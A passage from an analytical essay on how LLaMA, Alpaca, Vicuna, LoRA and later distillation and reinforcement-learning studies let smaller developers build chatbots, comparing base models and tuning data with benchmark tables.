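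Others soon got LLaMA-7B running on much weaker machines. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, at around ten seconds per token. The next day Anish Thite ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records a speed of one second per token on an older phone a day later. By then another programmer had released Dalai, a tool that installed and started LLaMA with two short commands.

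Gerganov wrote the original program in an evening, and volunteers then improved it. Justine Tunney (2023) describes a change that let the program use the weights directly from the file on disk instead of first copying them into memory. This made loading 100 times faster and halved the memory needed. After a month, 19,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which indicates interest but not regular use.

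### Self-Instruct

LLaMA was a base model and still needed instruction tuning. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford point out that a university group needed a strong base model and good examples of requests and answers to make a good assistant. To build Alpaca, they used LLaMA as the base model and produced the examples by adapting a method that other researchers had published in December 2022.

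That method was Self-Instruct. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own instruction-tuning data, starting from 175 tasks that the researchers had written by hand. It works in four steps:

1. The program shows GPT-3 eight existing instructions, six by people and two by the model, and asks for new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as labelling a review as positive or negative.
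3. GPT-3 writes examples. It usually produces an input first and then the answer. For classification it picks the label first, because otherwise it tends to write inputs that all have the same label. When asked for sentences to check for grammar mistakes, for instance, it mostly wrote correct ones.
4. The program discards faulty examples and any instruction too similar to one it already has, then adds the rest to the pool and repeats the process.

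This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data through OpenAI's API raised its score on a collection of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by OpenAI's own first instruction-tuned version. Much of the gain came from learning to answer at all, since the original GPT-3 produced irrelevant text and did not stop where it should.

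The improvement in human ratings almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, so more data of the same kind would have helped little. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answers with better ones from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's best general-purpose model at the time, the result improved by another 10%.

Self-Instruct had produced a good assistant from GPT-3 before LLaMA existed, but OpenAI held the tuned weights and only its customers could use them. Wang and colleagues warned that the method might work best with large models, and they had not tested it on a small one.

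### Alpaca

Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March, 17 days after LLaMA. The team started from the same 175 tasks, simplified the procedure and had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. OpenAI charged less than $500 for the 52,000 examples. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. Those 24 processor-hours are about 0.03% of the 82,432 that Meta used to pre-train the model.

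The five student authors then ran blind comparisons of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 on requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With a sample this size, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the models. LMSYS, the university group that later built the chatbot Vicuna, also thought the requests were too easy to help people tell good chatbots apart.

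Taori and colleagues acknowledge that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003, the model it was trained to imitate. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had not been true for decades. Alpaca had copied text-davinci-003's style, including its short answers, but 52,000 examples could not teach it everything the much larger model had learned. Later experiments measured how well this kind of imitation worked.

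Alpaca was also restricted by Meta's licence, which prohibited commercial use, and by OpenAI's terms, which prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The Stanford team published its data and training method, but took down its public demonstration because of hosting costs and weaknesses in its content filters. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Douwe Kiela, a Stanford professor who had worked at Facebook and Hugging Face, said that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA appeared, and that Alpaca attracted so much attention partly because its team was first.

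### Low-rank fine-tuning

Alpaca's training was cheap, but it still needed data-centre processors. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B takes roughly 107 GB of memory, at about 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA, which hobbyists were already using with Stable Diffusion, reduced the memory needed enough for fine-tuning to run on a gaming graphics card.

For each table of weights W that it adapts, LoRA trains only a correction, the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

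new table = W + B × A

The width of the narrow tables is called the rank. A low rank limits the kinds of correction that are possible, but adapting a model that already knows the language usually requires only a fairly simple change. In LLaMA-7B, a typical table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the correction has

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers

Correcting two tables in each of the model's 32 layers means training about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the total. Only these need extra memory for training. The software can store the rest at one byte each, which takes about 7 GB, plus some working space.

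Within days of Alpaca's release, the programmer Eric Wang published a version of its training code that used LoRA and finished within hours on a single gaming card. This produced a file of several megabytes, which people could share without passing on Meta's weights. Other groups found different ways around the licence. Pygmalion's developers, who made a chatbot for role-play, published files that worked only when the user combined them with a copy of LLaMA.

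By June, llama.cpp supported nine families of models derived from LLaMA, including versions for Chinese and French. Few of their makers could have pre-trained a comparable model themselves.

### Vicuna

The best-known chatbot of the spring was Vicuna, which students and professors from several universities, mostly in California, released on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes collecting about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. These examples cost nothing to generate and showed ChatGPT handling follow-up questions and long requests, while Alpaca's data contained only single exchanges.

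The Vicuna team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for a day on eight A100 processors. It trained the model only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so that Vicuna would learn to answer instead of imitating users. It also raised the maximum text length to 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit. The longer texts raised the cost to about $1,000. The team cut this to about $300 by renting spare machines that the cloud company could reclaim, and restarting training automatically after each interruption.

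LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The figure comes from 80 questions in eight categories, such as role-play, estimation and programming. For each question, the team gave the two chatbots' answers to OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, and asked it to rate each out of 10. Vicuna received 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, so

638 / 693 ≈ 92%

GPT-4 gave Vicuna an average rating of about 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7, but it also gave LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, an average of 6.4 when comparing it with Vicuna. Most of the scale therefore went unused, and the 8% gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT could represent a large difference in usefulness. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which chatbot it was compared with. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and programming,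 in which Vicuna was weak. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

The ratings are better evidence that fine-tuning improved LLaMA. GPT-4 rated Vicuna above both LLaMA-13B and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna was LLaMA with $300 of extra training, so that training must explain the difference between the two, though some of the difference may have been in the length and layout of the answers.

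### "We Have No Moat"

On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome. The memo argued that people working with open models had been catching up with Google and OpenAI while the two companies competed with each other. It said that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality but that the gap was closing very quickly.

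The memo argued mainly that LoRA made it faster to improve models. One person could produce an improved version in a day for about $100, and others could build on it, so small improvements accumulated. A company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose such improvements each time and could try far fewer ideas. The memo compared this with image generation, where Stable Diffusion had attracted add-ons and products that DALL-E 2 never did. It attributed both bursts of activity to the combination of a good downloadable model small enough for individuals to use and a cheap way to fine-tune it. People dispute whether these were the main causes, because much else changed in the same months.

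The memo was one employee's opinion. It correctly said that outsiders could adapt models faster and more cheaply than before, but it was much too optimistic about how close they were to the leading companies. One of its main pieces of evidence was the chart of GPT-4's ratings for Vicuna. It also said little about who would supply the next base model. Every improvement it described depended on weights that Meta had spent millions of dollars to produce, and volunteers could not make a stronger base model by fine-tuning LLaMA for $100 at a time.

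### The distance to GPT-4

LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced almost three years earlier. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Stanford released Alpaca. The table compares the LLaMA results, in percentages, with those that OpenAI published for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT. The two companies' test procedures differed somewhat.

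| Test | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.9 | 63.4 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.8 | 50.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 15.8 | 23.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

LLaMA-65B came within seven points of GPT-3.5 in knowledge and mathematics but solved only half as many programming problems. It was far behind GPT-4 on all three tests. Most hobbyists used smaller, weaker models. Touvron and colleagues raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score to 68.9% by instruction-tuning it on a large set of tasks, but that was still slightly below GPT-3.5's score.

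Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, looked back at this period for SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the Google memo. They tested models on GSM8K, HumanEval, the general-knowledge test TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each test they set the best score of the years 2022 to 2024 to 100, and they then took the average:

composite = (100 / 4) × sum of (model's score / best score)

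GPT-3.5 Turbo, the API version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7 on the composite. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, about 40% more than LLaMA-65B, so the models people were building on that spring would presumably have scored lower. The composite gives half its weight to mathematics and programming, which suits customers in 2026 better than someone who wanted help with a story in 2023. A composite based only on knowledge and ordinary prose would probably have shown a smaller gap.

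By this measure, no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, 17 months after LLaMA, when Llama 3.1 scored 86 with 405 billion parameters. It takes 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than twice as much as BLOOM, so the people who had run LLaMA on their laptops could not use it at home. Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, soon did better and came close to OpenAI's then-leading GPT-4o. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter, taking Meta's choice of a small model and a long training run much further.

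## Experiments that hold the tuning data fixed and change the base model

Alpaca and Vicuna started from LLaMA, a better base model than earlier open chatbots used, but they also had better tuning data, because their makers could copy answers from OpenAI's newest models. Their success therefore doesn't show how much LLaMA contributed. To measure that, researchers have to tune several base models on the same data and compare the results.

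### Four base models, one set of tuning data

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same set of roughly 490,000 examples. The examples included academic tasks, worked solutions to reasoning problems, conversations written by volunteers, and answers from OpenAI's models. The base models were Meta's OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, and a model from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI released in 2023 for research on how models develop during training.

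The table gives the scores after tuning, in percent. The HumanEval score allows ten attempts per problem. TyDiQA consists of questions in 11 languages, each about a passage given to the model. AlpacaEval is the share of 805 requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

| | OPT | Pythia | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 180 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
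| MMLU (knowledge) | 32.6 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.5 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 27.9 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| TyDiQA (reading) | 24.1 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.9 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| AlpacaEval (open requests) | 25.9 | 23.5 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| Average | 22.2 | 26.2 | 38.3 | 45.7 |

With the same tuning, Llama 2's average score was about twice OPT's. The differences between OPT and Pythia were mostly small, and some may be due to chance, since the mathematics test had only 200 questions.

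Wang and colleagues think the number of training tokens is the most likely reason for LLaMA's lead. But the 180 billion figure for OPT counts only the tokens in its training text, and Meta trained the largest version on 300 billion tokens. If it did the same with the smaller version, OPT and Pythia were trained on about the same number of tokens. Pythia's clearest lead over OPT is in programming, and its training text, the Pile, contains a lot of code, while OPT's contained no code collections. The experiment therefore measures how much the base model matters, but it cannot separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of its content.

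Scores from before the tuning show what the tuning added.

| | OPT | Pythia | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25.0 → 32.6 | 25.8 → 34.8 | 31.5 → 44.8 | 41.8 → 49.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 16.0 | 10.0 → 25.0 | 12.0 → 37.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.9 → 8.9 | 13.7 → 20.9 | 20.5 → 29.1 | 26.8 → 33.9 |

In programming, tuning raised every model's score by seven to nine points, so OPT stayed about 25 points behind Llama 2. The gap between them also held at 17 points on MMLU, but in mathematics it grew from nine points to more than 23. Tuning did not help the weak models catch up on any of the three tests, and untuned Llama 2 beat the tuned versions of OPT and Pythia on MMLU and in programming.

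The choice of tuning data mattered too. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-13B on 12 datasets one at a time, its average score ranged from 20.9 to 42.0, nearly as wide a range as between base models. Much of this spread came from AlpacaEval, where scores ran from 3.2 to 70.5 and had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. GPT-4, which judged the answers, apparently rated long, varied ones higher. MMLU scores hardly depended on the data, and 11 of the 12 datasets gave between 42.5 and 50.6. But mathematics scores ranged from 4.0 to 40.0, and the best dataset was a collection of worked solutions.

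### More imitation data or a better base model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether outsiders could copy ChatGPT by training a model on enough of its answers. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a dataset that compares ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data.

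About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written them, and they rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. As the researchers added data, the ratings soon stopped rising, and scores on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

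The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On requests that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time before the imitation training and 81% afterwards. ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when asked again. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked in one example how a machine-learning method improves on an older one, the imitation model gave an introduction, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who did not know the subject could easily have preferred it. The researchers also left programming requests out of the crowd evaluation because they did not expect the workers to judge them reliably.

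Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training text. They advise open developers to improve base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. However, they varied base-model quality mostly by varying size, and GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ in training text and design, so their evidence about base models is weaker than Wang and colleagues'.

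Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of real test questions each model answered correctly without examples in the prompt.

| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

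ChatGPT scored 31%, so narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the gap for LLaMA-13B and about a third for LLaMA-7B. Most of this improvement probably came from better use of facts learned in pretraining, since 6,000 examples can contain few of the facts in the test. Meta's evaluation supports this, because LLaMA-13B scored 31.9% there with 64 examples in the prompt and no tuning. A company that wanted short factual answers could therefore have gained a lot from inexpensive imitation, but it would still have needed a base model that had learned the facts.

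Wang and colleagues partly disagree with this pessimism, arguing that imitation can improve a model substantially if the copied answers cover enough different skills. Some of the dispute comes from how the models were tested. Tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT alone raised its MMLU score by seven points when the prompt contained no examples, but by only 1.3 points when it contained five, as in Gudibande and colleagues' test. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge was a gain in answering without examples, as it had been when Meta tuned OPT. But the same data also raised LLaMA-13B's mathematics score from 14.5% to 27.0%, with eight worked examples in the prompt both times, an improvement that is hard to explain as style.

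### Dolly and GPT4All

Some developers ran rougher versions of the same experiment while making products. On 24 March 2023 the software company Databricks announced Dolly, made by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model almost two years old, on Alpaca's data for 30 minutes on one machine. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) suggests that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT may come from good instruction data rather than larger or better base models.

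Conover and colleagues' evidence was a set of examples. Asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J wrote a dialogue about Poe's career, while Dolly wrote a letter. Asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J wrote about its tendency to procrastinate, while Dolly produced a numbered list, though it included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. These examples show that a weak base model can learn to follow instructions, which Conover and colleagues considered the notable result, rather than the quality of the text. They did not compare Dolly's knowledge with Alpaca's.

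Nomic AI, a start-up, built its first GPT4All model by tuning LLaMA-7B on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The project gained more than 20,000 GitHub stars within a week, and many people wanted to use the model commercially. LLaMA's licence did not allow this, so Nomic repeated the work on GPT-J and called the result GPT4All-J. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores on seven common-sense tests for the LLaMA and GPT-J models, both tuned and untuned.

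| Tuning | On GPT-J | On LLaMA-7B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.4 | 61.0 | 2.6 |
| Alpaca's data (Dolly and Alpaca) | 60.1 | 62.5 | 2.4 |
| Nomic's data, using LoRA | 58.1 | 60.3 | 2.2 |

LLaMA's lead was small before tuning, and neither kind of tuning changed it much. The tests probably understate the difference between the base models, because LLaMA was ahead on six of the seven, but GPT-J's lead of almost ten points on a set of easy science questions narrowed the gap between their averages. For comparison, text-davinci-003 scored 75.7.

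Neither pair isolates the effect of the base model. Dolly and Alpaca shared their data but not their training time, and Stanford had trained Alpaca for three hours. The GPT4All pair differs more. *GPT4All-J* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports that the LLaMA version was trained for four passes through about 438,000 examples. The GPT-J models used a newer collection of about 800,000 examples, with more poems and stories. The released GPT4All-J was trained for one pass through that collection, which changed all its weights. The table uses the LoRA version of GPT4All-J, which removes only the difference in which weights the training changed.

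GPT4All-J did no better than other well-known open models, so Nomic went back to LLaMA for its successor, Snoozy, this time the 13-billion-parameter version. Anand and colleagues give LLaMA's better base scores as the reason. Snoozy averaged 65.3, although it was tuned on about 739,000 examples, slightly fewer than GPT4All-J. Nomic gave up commercial use to get a stronger base model, even though it could retrain GPT4All-J for about $200.

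### The first Chatbot Arena rankings

In late April 2023 LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where a user talks to two anonymous chatbots at once and votes for the better one. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, turned the first 4,700 votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings predict how often one chatbot will beat another:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

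The table shows some of these ratings next to those in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which used 42,000 votes and added MMLU scores. Ratings depend on which chatbots are in the pool, and stronger ones joined after the first week, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

| Chatbot | Base model | Early May | Mid-June | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA | 1169 | 1061 | 52.1 |
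| Open Assistant | Pythia-12B | 1065 | 924 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | LLaMA | 1008 | 930 | 48.1 |
| Dolly 2.0 | Pythia-12B | 944 | 850 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | LLaMA | 932 | 826 | 47.0 |

Open Assistant, a volunteer project, had tuned Pythia on conversations people wrote for the purpose. The tuned model's May rating implies it would beat Alpaca 58% of the time, despite its weaker base model. By June the two models' ratings were level, although Alpaca scored 21 points higher on MMLU. Dolly 2.0, which Databricks built from Pythia and 15,000 examples its employees wrote, was also rated slightly above untuned LLaMA-13B but scored close to chance on MMLU.

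The likely explanation is that Open Assistant had better tuning data. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-13B on each dataset, the Open Assistant version won 58.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and the Alpaca version won 21.9%. Their MMLU scores were much closer, at 43.3% and 45.0% respectively. With the base model fixed, changing the data had a large effect on how often a judge preferred the answers and almost none on knowledge.

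The rankings therefore support part of Databricks' argument. Good data could make up for a weaker base model in casual conversation, but not on questions with a right answer, and someone choosing a chatbot by popularity might not have noticed the difference. The Arena is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because its chatbots differed in both base model and data, and LMSYS did not choose the early pairings at random.

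### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

Since 2022, researchers have fine-tuned small models on the reasoning steps written by stronger models. After 2023, leading models began to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering, and imitating this reasoning has produced gains too large to attribute to style.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning from commercial models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The model's GSM8K score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on which commercial model supplied the reasoning. The starting score probably understates the model's ability, since base models often fail to answer in the form a test expects. But training on questions and final answers alone raised the score only to 3.4%, so the reasoning mattered. On MATH, which contains much harder problems, training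 on the reasoning raised the score to between 12% and 16%, hardly more than the 11% from training on answers alone.

Reasoning also helps in tasks outside mathematics. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a small model that learned to carry out tasks on websites from a stronger model's recorded sessions. It completed 41.5% of the test tasks when the records included the stronger model's reasoning and 33.6% when they didn't. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the score further, to 31.0% or less. This suggests that the small model needed more than the stronger model's manner, since fragments of reasoning should otherwise have done less damage.

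These results considerably weaken Gudibande and colleagues' claim. Broad imitation of ordinary chat taught models mostly style, but training on a strong teacher's reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance on problems with checkable answers, though the size of the gain still depends on the base model.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average percentage scores on four mathematics tests. DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

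| Base model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Worst and best of the 11 teachers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 14.5 to 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.6 | 18.2 to 34.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.3 | 35.2 to 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 55.8 | 40.2 to 61.9 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.1 | 54.1 to 77.4 |

With the same teacher, the best base model finished 49 points above the worst. Changing the teacher never changed a base model's score by more than about 23 points. Qwen-3-4B scored twice as high as a LLaMA model with twice its parameters, so size does not explain the ranking. The table shows final scores, so part of these gaps existed before training.

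A stronger teacher was not always better. All five base models learned more from Magistral-Small, which scored 71.0 on the tests itself, than from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.3. Yang and colleagues explain this with a ratio:

suitability = average rank of the teacher's tokens / average surprisal

Rank is a token's position in the student's list of likely next tokens, and surprisal is higher when the student gives the token a lower probability. A low ratio of rank to surprisal is good. It means the teacher often writes tokens that the student would probably not have written, but which were still near the top of its list. Across the five base models, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the final scores. A base model thus learns best from reasoning slightly beyond its habits, and may learn little from a teacher whose way of working is too unfamiliar.

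*LIMO* (2025) comes closest to repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA with Llama 2. It trained two generations of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen on the same small set of worked solutions. After this training, the older Qwen1.5 solved 10.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and Qwen2.5 solved 57.1%. On an easier test they scored 60.4% and 94.8%. Both were chat versions that Alibaba had already tuned, so that earlier tuning may account for some of the difference, but *LIMO* attributes it mainly to better pre-training.

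### The same reinforcement learning on different base models

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model, and it doesn't need a teacher. The model attempts problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A trailing actor could do this without access to anyone's API, but it doesn't work if the model never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to reward.

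Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave identical training to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can write

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

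The researchers then trained Llama on examples of these habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before starting the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example reached a wrong answer, but gained nothing from examples that contained only filler text. The base model had therefore limited the gain from reinforcement learning, until a small amount of imitation removed that limit. This is the best evidence here against treating a base model's quality as fixed. However, the experiment used only one puzzle, which requires little knowledge, and a missing habit is much easier to teach than missing facts.

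In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues applied the same training recipe to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. The table shows five of the models, with percentage scores before and after training. The average covers six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Average | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
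| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The average gains do not simply follow the starting scores. Llama gained almost as much as the similar-sized Qwen, but after training it was still far below Qwen's starting score. Llama closed most of its gap with Qwen on school mathematics but made no progress on competition problems. The training differed slightly between models. Zeng and colleagues gave some weaker models simpler prompts, and they matched the difficulty of the problems to each model because they had found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model.

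Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model could already produce every successful line of reasoning, but did so less often. Two later experiments support this for at least some training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve 29 school problems that it had previously got wrong. The original model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model wrote most of the text, and a program substituted the trained model's choice at about 4% of the tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training.

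Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-Small-24B. Even with up to 128 attempts per problem, the original model stayed at least 13 points behind the trained one, so training had done more than make its existing solutions more frequent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests both findings can be right. Training mostly makes the base model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it. On either view, a base model that is far from solving a problem gains little from training.

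Mistral-7B, the oldest of Zeng and colleagues' models, gives some idea of what these methods might have done for builders in 2022. After training, it scored 75.0% on GSM8K, well above the 57.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5, though its training included problems from the same collection. For a narrow task whose answers a program can check, a developer behind the frontier could have used this technique to get much further with a weak base model than anyone did at the time. But Mistral-7B still solved almost no competition problems, and as its answers grew longer, many turned into mixed-language gibberish.

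## What the cases share, and what else changed in early 2023

Experiments with fixed tuning data show that cheap training can achieve more with a better base model. But they don't establish that LLaMA caused the burst of building in spring 2023, because ChatGPT, lower API prices and better tuning data arrived within about four months of each other. The earlier cases help show what builders lacked before then.

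| Case | Builder | Base model, and who paid for it | What it could do | What it could not do | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Dungeon's Dragon | Latitude | GPT-3; OpenAI | Keep a story coherent for hundreds of actions | Keep a dependable map or inventory | OpenAI |
| NovelAI | Anlatan | GPT-J; Google lent the chips | Continue fiction in a chosen style | Get facts right reliably | Nobody, once it had the weights |
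| BLOOM through Petals | Volunteers | BLOOM; the French government | Give home users a model of GPT-3's size | Write faster than about one token a second | The volunteers, by disconnecting |
| Flan-T5 | Google | T5; Google | Beat GPT-3 on MMLU | Write long texts or code, probably | Nobody, after release |
| Toolformer | Meta | GPT-J; Google lent the chips | Solve one-step arithmetic problems | Combine several tools | Nobody but Meta |
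| CodeGen tuned for chip design | Thakur and colleagues | CodeGen; Salesforce | Beat OpenAI's best code model on 17 problems | Match it at general programming | Nobody, after release |
| DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion | Hobbyists | Stable Diffusion; Stability AI | Draw a particular person or pet | Follow descriptions quite as well as DALL-E 2 | Nobody, after release |
| Alpaca and Vicuna | University groups | LLaMA; Meta | Hold a conversation that judges often liked | Match ChatGPT in mathematics and programming | Meta and OpenAI, but only through their terms |
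| Dolly | Databricks | GPT-J; Google lent the chips | Follow simple instructions | Get facts right reliably | OpenAI, whose terms covered the tuning data |

In every case but Flan-T5, someone other than the builder paid for the base model, which was by far the largest cost. The results were most useful when a person could throw away bad outputs, as with stories and pictures, or when the job was narrow. An API owner could end a project at any time, but once people had downloaded a model's weights, the owner could only enforce the licence. That risk worried companies and universities much more than hobbyists.

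Some cases fit this pattern badly. Flan-T5 did well even though its base model had seemed weak, and the chip-design model beat a stronger rented one. The university laboratory behind PolyCoder pre-trained its own model, but the result was weaker than GPT-Neo.

### What builders lacked

A trailing actor could lack a capable base model, a model small enough to run, permission to use a model freely, or a stronger model to learn from. Before LLaMA, every general-purpose option had at least one of these gaps. GPT-J contained too little knowledge, BLOOM and OPT-175B were too large for most people to run, and OpenAI decided what its customers could build on GPT-3.

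LLaMA was a capable base model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta had the computing power and expertise to train it, and Rethink Priorities had ranked the lack of these as the main obstacles for other developers. The leak didn't change the licence, but it made the files available to anyone. OpenAI's API provided the stronger model to learn from. This was the least new of the four, since the API had been on sale since 2020.

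Builders who trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models could lose permission to use it commercially, because of OpenAI's terms on competing models. The start-up MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, dealt with this by tuning two versions of its MPT-7B model. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML tuned the Chat version on sources that included ChatGPT conversations and Alpaca's data. It tuned the Instruct version on examples from Databricks' employees and a dataset from Anthropic. Of the two, only the Instruct version allowed commercial use.

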